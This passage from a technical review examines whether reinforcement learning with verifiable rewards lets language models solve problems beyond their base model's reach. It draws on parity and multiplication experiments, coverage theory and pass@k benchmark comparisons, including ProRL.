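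Next-token prediction fails in this proof partly because of the choice of model. A linear classifier that sees only the input bits can't represent their parity, however much data it gets. Transformers can represent it, so for them the argument depends on parity being hard to learn from examples. Tsilivis and colleagues also show that the threshold of 1/3 doesn't depend on the details of their linear model. A logistic model that can use every product of input bits except the full parity gives the same probabilities for the first token, and so the same threshold.

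### Experiments with transformers

Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on strings of 50 bits with p = 0.25. After about 10 million training texts, greedy accuracy was still around 50%. They then switched to GRPO, rewarding only a correct final token, and greedy accuracy rose to 100% after a tiny fraction as many samples. The typical answer grew from 1 token to 50. In separate runs with 25 bits, next-token prediction alone began to succeed at about p = 1/3, as the calculation predicts. Sampled accuracy matched (1 + p)/2.

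When reinforcement learning started too early, answers sometimes grew longer without becoming correct, because the model had not yet learned the long form. With p = 0.05, none of the reinforcement learning algorithms worked reliably when started after 20,000 steps of next-token prediction, and all of them worked more often when started after 50,000.

Next-token prediction alone can eventually succeed on short strings. Some runs with 11 or 12 bits learned parity after long training, although at 12 bits only one run in three did so within 100,000 steps. The advantage of adding reinforcement learning, measured in training samples, appeared to grow exponentially with string length between 6 and 12 bits. This range is too small to extrapolate from with confidence, but the result agrees with the theory that the short form is learnable in principle but takes too much training in practice.

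To test why answers get longer, the researchers ran a variation with 15 bits. They added medium-length texts that skip about half of the running products, then subtracted a length penalty from the reward. When training started from a late checkpoint, which had already learned the medium form, the model became accurate and brief. Training with the penalty failed from an early checkpoint, which could carry out only the longest form. So in this task, answers grow because the longer form is the one the model can get right.

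Tsilivis and colleagues also put errors in the training texts. When each step had a 10% chance of being wrong, mistakes accumulated over long answers, and after next-token prediction the model's sampled answers were no better than guesses. With some combinations of reinforcement learning algorithm and sampling temperature, the model still learned a general solution. The researchers leave the explanation to future work.

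### Multiplication and school mathematics

Parity may be too shallow a problem to represent reasoning, since a transformer could in principle compute it in one step. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to multiply numbers of four, five or seven digits. The long training texts showed each step of the usual school method, while the short ones gave only the product.

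A guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is almost never right, so the checker removes nearly all the short answers in one round. If long answers are always right and short ones are right with probability g, each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1/g. That factor is 2 for parity and enormous for multiplication. Greedy decoding also has a different threshold here, about one half, because long and short answers differ in their first token and greedy decoding follows the more common one.

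With p = 0.25 and five-digit numbers, greedy accuracy stayed near zero during next-token prediction, then rose rapidly under GRPO if the starting checkpoint had already partly learned the method. In the hardest case, seven-digit numbers with p = 0.1, none of three models learned the long form despite up to 38 hours of training on a GPU, so reinforcement learning failed.

The researchers then tested the pretrained model Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They fine-tuned it on half of the problems, keeping the reasoning in only 5% of the solutions, and ran GRPO on the other half. Fine-tuning alone left the model less accurate than one fine-tuned on complete solutions. GRPO quickly closed this gap. When it started from the earliest fine-tuning checkpoint, most answers were long and correct after about 100 steps.

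Accuracy then rose further, and after thousands of steps the answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning solutions. Tsilivis and colleagues think that the model was by then drawing on its pretraining. Two checkpoints fine-tuned without any reasoning also improved greatly under GRPO, though their answers did not get longer. This too suggests that the model had something other than the rare long solutions to draw on.

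Results on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, were broadly similar but more difficult to interpret. The researchers believe the Llama models they used there had been heavily fine-tuned on MATH before release. The sampled answers sometimes differed greatly from the solutions in the experiment, so the mechanism from the parity task may explain only part of the gain.

### How far the parity result reaches

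In the parity task, the model answers correctly far more reliably after reinforcement learning than before, which establishes the weakest of the three senses of "exceed". The task's design rules out the stronger senses, because the training texts contain the right procedure and the model already writes it out in a share p of its samples before reinforcement learning. With p = 0.25, a set of 16 samples has about a 99% chance of including at least one complete and correct calculation.

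A user could also get the right answer from the base model without a checker, by taking a majority vote. At p = 0.25, 62.5% of sampled answers are right, so in the idealised model a vote over 101 samples is correct more than 99% of the time. At p = 0.01, only 50.5% are right, and the same reliability takes about 54,000 samples. Reinforcement learning does the search once, during training, and afterwards a single greedy answer is enough. This is a large practical gain, but it comes from a method the base model already had.

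The result does refute one strong form of the sceptical view, that a reasonable amount of extra next-token prediction on the same text would do just as well, because it didn't on 50-bit parity. A developer who knew which texts to favour could remove half of the short ones and raise p from 0.25 to 0.40 without reinforcement learning. That choice is obvious for parity, but for a web-sized collection of text nobody knows in advance which ways of writing a solution a model will be able to carry out.

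### When the checker itself has to be learned

In the parity task, the checker is given. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), asks why reinforcement learning would help even when developers must train the checker on the same data they could have used to train the model directly.

Swamy and colleagues mainly consider training on human preferences, where people compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers can use these comparisons "offline", by directly making the preferred answers more probable. They can also work "online", by training a reward model to predict the human choices and then training the language model on the reward model's scores for newly written answers. The online route adds no human judgments. Information theory implies that passing the data through a reward model can lose information but not add any, and that sampling answers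 from the language model can't add any either. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal optimisation both routes lead to the same result, if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of preferences.

Online training works better in practice. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports results for a 1.4-billion-parameter language model that summarises posts, using GPT-4o to judge its summaries against human ones. The model's win rate was 49.7% after offline training and 52.2% after a second pass over the same data. Online training from the same starting point gave a win rate of 56.1%, and online training on top of the offline model gave 59.3%. All the runs used the same loss function and settings, so the differences came from the training data.

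Swamy and colleagues explain this by a generation-verification gap, in which checking an answer is simpler than producing one, as it is for many problems. Judging a route through a maze, in their example, requires knowing only whether it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. If neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, a good checker can be trained from fewer comparisons than a good writer. Reinforcement learning then uses the checker to train a writer, searching only among writers that are optimal for some simple checker, a much smaller set than all possible writers.

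Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one as large as the language model, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the quantity of new samples doesn't explain the advantage.

If this account is right, online training should lose its advantage when checking is no easier than writing. The researchers tested this in two ways. With summaries of only two words, online training won 23.2% of comparisons and offline training won 21.9%. In the second test, the reward measured how much of a hidden reference summary the model reproduced. A perfect checker would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training scored 0.352 and offline training scored 0.354.

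These experiments cover one kind of task with fairly small models, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals. They expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited data, because enough examples would teach the writer directly. In their tests, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as they added data. They take this to mean that they had far too few comparisons to reach that limit.

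RLVR differs from this setting because its checker is usually a program rather than a learned model. Unit tests or a proof checker can also correctly grade answers that appear in no dataset, so the argument about lost information doesn't apply to them directly. The parity task is more limited, because a short training text already contains everything the checker needs, which is an input and its parity. Next-token prediction trains the model to produce that parity in one step, which it can't learn to do with a reasonable amount of computation. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of information to choose between answers the model has already written.

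## Why exploration stays close to the base model, in theory

In the parity task, reinforcement learning strengthened a procedure that the model already wrote out in some of its samples. Several theorists have asked whether RLVR can do more than that. They find that the rarer an answer is under the base model, the more training it takes to learn, and that very rare answers take an impractical amount. But several of their central results apply to one problem at a time, whereas in practice a model trains on thousands of problems with the same parameters.

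### The optimum under a penalty

The original version of GRPO penalises KL divergence from the starting model. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, derive the best possible model under such a penalty. For a single prompt x, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left(r(x,y)-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)$$

where q is the base model, π is the trained model and r is the reward. A larger β means a weaker penalty. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability π(y|x) is zero, with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

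$$r(x,y)-\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+1\right)-\lambda=0$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers. With a reward of 0 or 1, every correct answer gains a factor of e^β relative to every wrong one. If the base model is right with probability p, the optimal model is right with probability

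$$\frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{p\,e^{\beta}+1-p}$$

With β = 10, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of about 22,000. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability 0.01, the optimal model gives it with probability about 0.9955. If the base model's probability is one in a billion, it rises only to about 0.00002, and if it is zero, it stays zero.

The probabilities of all correct answers are multiplied by the same factor, so their relative frequencies don't change. If the base model uses a textbook method ten times as often as an elegant one, so does the optimal model. When the elegant method disappears in a real training run, the cause must be something that isn't in the formula, such as the limited number of samples.

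The formula also allows rare answers to become likely, because developers choose β. At β = 21, the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer would rise to about 57%. As the penalty disappears, the optimal model approaches the base model restricted to its correct answers, which is always right. But the formula describes where training would end with unlimited samples, and a real run has to sample the answer before it can reinforce it.

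### Answers too rare to sample

A language model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so every token and every finite string of tokens has a positive probability. In the strict sense, the support of any such model, even an untrained one, contains every possible answer.

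Wu and colleagues therefore introduce a cutoff ε and consider only the correct answers above it:

$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(q)=\{\,y \text{ correct}: q(y\mid x)>\varepsilon\,\}$$

The effective support is the set of correct answers likely enough to appear in a feasible number of samples. (Wu and colleagues call this the "empirical support" and use "effective support" for all correct answers with non-zero probability.) They count all reasoning that leads to the same verified result as one answer. Without this grouping, almost nothing would qualify, because any particular solution of several thousand tokens is extremely improbable. But it also means that a new method for reaching an old result doesn't count as expanding the support.

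The cutoff depends on the number of samples. An answer with probability p appears in none of k samples with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/k. If an answer never appears in 8,192 samples, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 0.00037, or 1 in 2,700. A run that visits a problem 512 times and samples 16 rollouts each time also draws 8,192 samples, although the model changes during training.

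### How much a reward can teach

GRPO learns from a prompt only when its group contains both successes and failures. With G rollouts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^G. One can also ask how much information a single pass/fail reward carries. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* measures this by the entropy of the reward, in bits:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

As *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows, the entropy is highest when the model succeeds half the time. Both quantities fall quickly as successes become rare:

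| Success rate | Groups of 64 with at least one success | Information per reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 47% | 0.081 bits |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 0.011 bits |
| 0.01% | 0.64% | 0.0015 bits |

At a success rate of one in 10,000, about 680 rewards carry as much information as one reward at a success rate of 50%. Nearly all of that information comes from the successes, which carry about 13.3 bits each. A failure carries almost none because it was nearly certain.

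A written solution with the same probability carries all 13.3 bits the first time the model trains on it. These figures are upper limits, since an update may not use all the available information.

### What pretraining leaves within reach

Because exploration starts from the base model, it matters how well next-token prediction prepares that model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a coverage profile:

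$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right)$$

Here π is a source of good answers and π̂ is the trained model. The profile is the share of good answers that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the source, so lower is better. Suppose the source always gives the one correct answer to each problem. If the model assigns that answer a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 on 5% of problems, the profile at N = 1,000 is 0.05.

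Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For reinforcement learning, they write only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary, and that this is less well understood.

Chen and colleagues' main result is that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage even when the loss is too high to guarantee it. The loss on a whole answer adds up over its tokens, so the KL divergence from the text tends to grow with the length of the answers. Under a simple bound based on KL divergence, the number of samples needed would then grow exponentially with length. Chen and colleagues prove a better bound for the model that best fits its training data, in which coverage improves faster than the loss and doesn't depend on length in this way.

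KL divergence and coverage can give different results. Suppose a certain answer makes up one in 10,000 of all answers and is missing from a model's 1,000 training examples. A model that matches the frequencies in its examples gives that answer a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, yet the model misses only one answer in 10,000. It still covers typical answers, but the answer it has lost may be a rare, brilliant solution.

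These guarantees assume that the model class can represent the distribution of the text exactly and that the text contains good answers to the task reasonably often. Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph-reasoning task, where coverage sometimes got worse while the KL divergence was still improving. Coverage predicted pass@N at large N better than KL divergence did. They suggest choosing between checkpoints with a tournament that compares their coverage, rather than by lowest loss, and they propose optimiser changes that provably improve coverage.

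### Searching for a hidden answer

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) ask in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* whether a better algorithm could make up for a base model with poor coverage. They study algorithms that can obtain answers only by sampling from the base model or reweighted versions of it, and they count the samples an algorithm draws separately from the rewards it requests. Their coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the optimal penalised model to its probability under the base model. C is roughly the number of base-model samples needed to find a high-reward answer by chance.

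They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm needs on the order of C samples, up to a cap that depends on the strength of the penalty, unless it checks a sizeable fraction of all possible answers. The proof uses a case with one good answer that the base model rarely gives. Reweighting the base model makes this answer common only if the parameters point almost exactly in the right direction. An algorithm can either search through the directions, which takes exponentially more work as the number of dimensions grows, or keep sampling until the answer appears.

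Foster and colleagues propose an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs only a moderate number of reward checks, although the number of samples still grows with C. It draws many answers from the base model but checks a prompt-answer pair only if it differs enough from the pairs already checked. It then fits a reward predictor to the results and uses the predictor to select among further samples. This would help most when checking takes a lot of time or compute, as it can for formal proofs, but the base model still has to generate the rare answer.

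Foster and colleagues assume that training changes only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. Their lower bound also uses a single prompt, so the algorithm cannot train on easier problems.

### Losing good answers during training

A base model with good coverage can lose it during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse. They measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to get one optimal answer, so a lower number means better coverage.

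Policy gradient training can start to lose the best answer even as the average reward rises. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the model gives them with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The average reward is about 0.77. If each answer has its own score, the policy gradient changes that score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. With a learning rate of 1, one update therefore raises the score of the common answer worth 0.9 by 0.089, but raises the score of the rarer answer worth 1 by only 0.039. The average reward rises to 0.79, while the probability of the best answer falls from 16.7% to 16.5%.

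Huang and colleagues prove that this can go much further. They construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six samples on average to produce the best answer, but plain policy gradient training makes that answer exponentially rare before making it likely again, even though the average reward keeps rising. To get within ε of the best possible reward, training needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε. Drawing 25 samples from the base model and keeping the one with the highest reward would find the best answer about 99% of the time.

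The proof uses exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer, so neither sampling noise nor interference between problems causes the collapse. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve pulls it back only after it has lost most of its coverage.

This proof doesn't apply directly to RLVR with rewards of only 0 and 1, because the average reward on a single prompt is then the probability of a correct answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. The construction needs partial credit, which some developers give for passing some of the tests. With many prompts and shared parameters, average reward could also rise while the chance of solving a particular hard problem falls, but through a different mechanism.

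To fix this, Huang and colleagues repeatedly reset the reference model for the KL penalty to the latest version of the model being trained. Each stage can then use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. If every stage reaches its optimum, ten stages with β = 1 give the same result as one stage with β = 10. They prove that if each stage is accurate enough, then on most prompts the model keeps at least half of the base model's probability of an optimal answer.

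Resets keep the base model's reachable answers within reach, but finding very rare ones still takes many samples. In the simplified version of PPO that Huang and colleagues analyse, the number of samples grows in proportion to the base model's coverage coefficient. Their full guarantees again assume fixed features and treat each response as a single unit instead of a sequence of tokens.

### How easier problems move the limit

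Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so a typical run would never see a success. If the accuracy per step rises to 0.9, the model solves it about 12% of the time, and nearly every group of 64 rollouts contains a success. The training signal for this improvement can come from shorter problems that use the same kinds of steps:

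| Accuracy per step | 2-step problems | 5-step problems | 20-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 59% | 12% |

Practice on the easier problems brings the harder ones within reach, as in the earlier example of a problem with two rare steps, but here it does so because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. We therefore can't predict from the base model's success rate alone whether training can reach the 20-step problem. That also depends on which other problems are in the training set and how much their steps have in common.

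*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a one-layer transformer. The model receives a starting state and a list of operations to apply in order. It already performs each operation perfectly but has to learn which one comes next, and it is rewarded only for reaching the correct final state. Starting from nearly random choices, the model can learn short lists, but beyond a critical length the gradient becomes exponentially small.

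When trained on lists of mixed lengths, the model learns the short ones first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady if the lengths increase gradually, but if there is a large gap between them, it stalls for a long time and then jumps. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained a model to multiply numbers of different lengths, though with large gaps, progress sometimes stalled until the end of training.

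The proof assumes that the model has already mastered the individual operations, so it shows how RLVR can teach a model to combine them, but not how RLVR could discover an operation the model has never learned. The 20-step calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and similar across problems. If a hard problem needs one unusual idea that appears nowhere else in the training set, practising the other 19 steps won't teach it.

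Rewarding intermediate steps is another way to move the limit. If a checker could mark each of the 20 steps and let the model retry from the last correct one, a model that gets each step right half the time would need about two tries per step, or 40 in total, instead of a million complete attempts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a similar contrast for a linear model. When only the final answer is rewarded, the number of reward queries needed to go beyond what the base model covers can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. With a reward after every token, it grows only linearly. Most RLVR checkers can't provide such rewards, because comparing an answer with a stored result or running unit tests doesn't show whether a partial solution is correct so far.

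### What the support argument proves

In an appendix to *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues state a theorem that RLVR can never give positive probability to an answer that has zero probability under the base model. They argue that the model never samples such an answer, so the answer contributes nothing to the gradient and its probability stays at zero. The theorem doesn't constrain a softmax model in practice, because a softmax model gives every answer some probability. The proof also assumes that an answer can gain probability only if the model samples it, which ignores the effect of shared parameters.

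In a second theorem, on effective support, Wu and colleagues bound how far the probability of an unsampled answer can rise, and argue that it remains negligible if it starts small enough. But their bound multiplies together the possible increases at every token in the answer. If training makes every token of a 1,000-token solution just 2% more probable, the whole solution becomes about 400 million times more probable. A solution that started at one in a billion would then appear about 40% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a long solution entering the effective support during an ordinary training run.

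An earlier version of the paper, *On the Limits of RLVR*, announced a proof that RLVR "predominantly preserves the support of the base model". The 2026 version presents the work as an empirical investigation. It reports that RLVR occasionally adds answers to the effective support, but that the models tested usually lost more answers than they gained.

The argument does hold for an isolated problem with a reward only for the final answer. If the base model solves it with probability p, and nothing else in training changes that probability, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. If a problem shares steps with easier ones, we can't tell from theory alone whether RLVR will teach the model to solve it.

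## Benchmark comparisons with many samples per problem

Theory alone can't settle whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems, so researchers test this by sampling hundreds or thousands of answers to each test problem from a model before and after RLVR. They then compare how many problems each version solves. In most of these comparisons, the trained model is far ahead on the first attempt, but the base model catches up as the number of samples grows and often ends up solving more problems.

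### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known comparison. For mathematics, they compared five pretrained models with RLVR versions that other groups had released. Four of the pretrained models were from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth was Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the RLVR versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that ran GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. The six test sets ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, which has 30 hard competition problems. For programming and for mathematics with images, the base models had already been fine-tuned.

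The researchers gave both versions of each model the same prompt, with no worked examples. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. They drew 128 answers per problem on most of the larger test sets and 1,024 on the small competition sets.

The RLVR models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of 272 technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two stronger RLVR models began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but ended up behind. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck. The researchers also read some of the correct answers to the hardest math problems and found sound reasoning for most of those problems.

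### What changes as training continues

Yue and colleagues also did their own training, starting from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. They used 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested the model on 821 others from the same collection, as well as on MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems. The results for GRPO, in per cent, were:

| | Before RLVR | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps |
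|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, pass@1 | 9.9 | 26.1 | 33.6 | 42.5 |
| Training problems, pass@256 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| New Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 63.9 |
| MATH500, pass@1 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 76.3 |
| MATH500, pass@256 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |

In the researchers' main example, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% between steps 150 and 450, while pass@256 fell. On new problems from the same collection, pass@1 rose by only 3 points over that period, while pass@256 fell by more than 4. Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than a point. On MATH500, pass@256 rose by a point before it fell.

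Much of the loss therefore came from continuing to train after accuracy on new problems had nearly levelled off. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

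They trace this to what RLVR rewards. If a model gets one of eight rollouts right and its true success rate is also one in eight, its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can't noticeably raise pass@256, and it makes the model's answers less varied. Even a problem the model solves only 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%, so the possible gain there is small too.

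Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a falling average does not show that a model has gained no new abilities. They tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model can fail 256 times on a problem that it occasionally solves. But they also found that training only on problems with no successful rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult test sets, which chance would not explain.

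Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found little difference between them. Pass@1 on the new Omni-MATH problems ranged from 23.8% to 28.1%, more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so no algorithm came close to making the model reliable on every problem it could occasionally solve. At k = 256, three of the six algorithms beat the base model on these problems and all six did on MATH500, but only by about a point or less. After a short training run, the model could therefore solve about as many problems as before, whereas the crossing curves suggest it would solve fewer.

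Yue and colleagues tried other remedies. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 rollouts improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's helped a little, so reduced variety explains only part of the loss.

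### Whether the trained model solves different problems

Two models can have the same pass@k but solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues listed which AIME 2024 problems the base and RLVR versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model each solved at least once. The base model solved 23 of the 30, and the RLVR model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a published excerpt of the programming results, the RLVR model solved one problem that the base model had missed and missed four that the base model had solved. Nearly every problem the RLVR model solved was therefore one the base model could also solve.

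The researchers then asked whether the base model would have been likely to write the trained model's answers. They measured this by perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities of the answer's T tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)^{-1/T}$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token in an answer a probability of 1, and larger values mean that it gave the tokens lower probabilities. For two AIME problems, they drew 16 answers from each version and computed their perplexity under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model gave their tokens relatively high probabilities.

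Yue and colleagues conclude that all of the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. The perplexity test is weak evidence for such a broad claim because it covers only two problems. Perplexity also averages over tokens, which can hide a rare step. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, even though the solution could depend on that token. The comparison of solved problems is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer.

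### Distillation can widen the solvable set

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that DeepSeek had trained on long solutions written by its much larger R1 model. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's throughout the curve, including at large k, where a version of the same base model trained with RLVR had no such advantage. A model of this size could therefore learn to solve more problems, but RLVR lacked a way to find the solutions.

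Distillation doesn't always improve pass@k at large k. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues found this in *RLVR vs. Distillation* when they trained models on a teacher's answers to familiar kinds of problems. They conjecture that distillation improves pass@k at large k only when the teacher's answers contain new knowledge. On their account, learning only the teacher's style of reasoning makes the student more accurate on easier questions and less accurate on the hardest. They found the same pattern with RLVR.

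Wu and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems, once with next-token prediction on written solutions and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They then sampled 256 answers to each of 1,547 test problems. Across six test sets, the model trained with next-token prediction solved 101 problems that the base model had failed and failed 50 that the base model had solved. For the model trained with DAPO, these counts were 48 and 112. On MATH500, DAPO scored 85.0% with one sample per problem, compared with 78.2% for next-token prediction, but with 256 samples it scored 95.2%, compared with 99.0%.

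In this experiment, next-token prediction expanded the set of problems the model could solve and reinforcement learning shrank it, the reverse of what the argument for exploration predicts. But next-token prediction had complete solutions to learn from, while DAPO received only a verdict on each of its own attempts. The comparison therefore favours copying good solutions when somebody has already written them, and doesn't show how to solve problems that have no written solution.

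### ProRL and the case for longer training

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), published in 2025 by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, is the main counterexample to Yue and colleagues' conclusion. They argued that RLVR can discover solutions missing from the base model if it runs long enough and includes unfamiliar kinds of tasks, unlike mathematics and programming, which base models have already practiced extensively.

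They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so this base model could already write long chains of thought. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate NVIDIA report on the resulting model, describes a training set of about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 24,000 in programming, 25,000 in science, 37,000 logic puzzles and 10,000 tests of following instructions. The puzzles covered 96 kinds of task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers.

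Several parts of the recipe kept the model's answers varied. The developers sampled at a high temperature of 1.2 and loosened the clipping rule so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster. They also dropped prompts whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed. They kept a small KL penalty, but repeatedly reset its reference model to a recent version of the model in training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the penalty from a fixed reference model eventually dominates the objective, and that ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps.

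The developers trained the model in eight successive runs and intervened when performance dropped or levelled off. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs. Average pass@1 improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

In Liu and colleagues' most important result, the base model failed on some tasks at every sampling budget they tried, while the trained model succeeded on those tasks 100% of the time. If the base model really could not solve them, RLVR did more than improve its reliability.

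### Testing ProRL with thousands of samples

Wu and colleagues, who include Liu and three other ProRL developers, tested the model with far more samples, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and up to 2,048 on most other tests. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems (a pass@8192 of 93.3%). The first version of ProRL solved 25 (83.3%), all of which the base model also solved. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so some of these successes may be lucky guesses.

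The second version of ProRL gained 48 solutions and lost 175 across mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. Since Wu and colleagues group solutions by their final result, these are in effect counts of problems. They found more losses than gains in the other models they tested as well. The percentages in this table follow from their counts:

| Model after RLVR | Largest k | Gained, out of those the base model failed | Lost, out of those the base model solved |
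|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 8,192 | 48 of 841 (5.7%) | 175 of 2,563 (6.8%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 8,192 | 28 of 633 (4.4%) | 56 of 2,771 (2.0%) |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 8,192 | 26 of 633 (4.1%) | 86 of 2,771 (3.1%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 4,096 | 8 of 509 (1.6%) | 23 of 2,441 (0.9%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 4,096 | 16 of 453 (3.5%) | 23 of 2,497 (0.9%) |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 256 | 83 of 1,547 − 865 = 682 (12.2%) | 104 of 865 (12.0%) |

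All six models could solve fewer problems after reinforcement learning, but the base models had already solved most of the problems, so many more could be lost than gained. ProRL lost nearly four times as many problems as it gained, but the percentage it lost of the problems its base model had solved is close to the percentage it gained of those its base model had not. For the other five models, the percentage gained is higher than the percentage lost.

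Some problems would change columns by chance even without training. These chance changes should add about equally to the gains and the losses, so the difference between the two is more informative than either count. For ProRL, the difference of 127 is far too large to be chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a difference of 21 or more would arise about one time in seven for OLMo, and a difference of 7 would arise about one time in three for Phi-4. For OLMo, then, many problems changed columns, but there is little clear evidence of a net loss.

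Wu and colleagues also found that ProRL raised average accuracy in mathematics from 54.5% to 65.4% over 32 samples per problem, while halving the entropy of the model's final answers, a measure of how varied they are. The model's choice of individual tokens became slightly more varied, which means it worded its reasoning in more ways even as it reached fewer different answers.

### Puzzles on which ProRL did gain

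These counts leave out the Reasoning Gym puzzles, on which ProRL's developers had reported some of their largest gains. Wu and colleagues tested those separately, with up to 16,384 samples, and found that part of the apparent gain came from formatting, because the base model often gave the right answer in a form the checker rejected. For example, it might put spaces between the letters of a palindrome, or write out the whole equation when asked to factorise 561, although the checker accepted only the factors. A model that makes such a mistake every time scores zero no matter how many samples it generates.

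The researchers improved the prompts and made the checker accept equivalent forms of an answer. The base model then came close to ProRL at large k on the palindrome task and one version of graph colouring, a task in which connected points must have different colours. It overtook ProRL on other tasks, such as counting animals' legs and working out family relationships.

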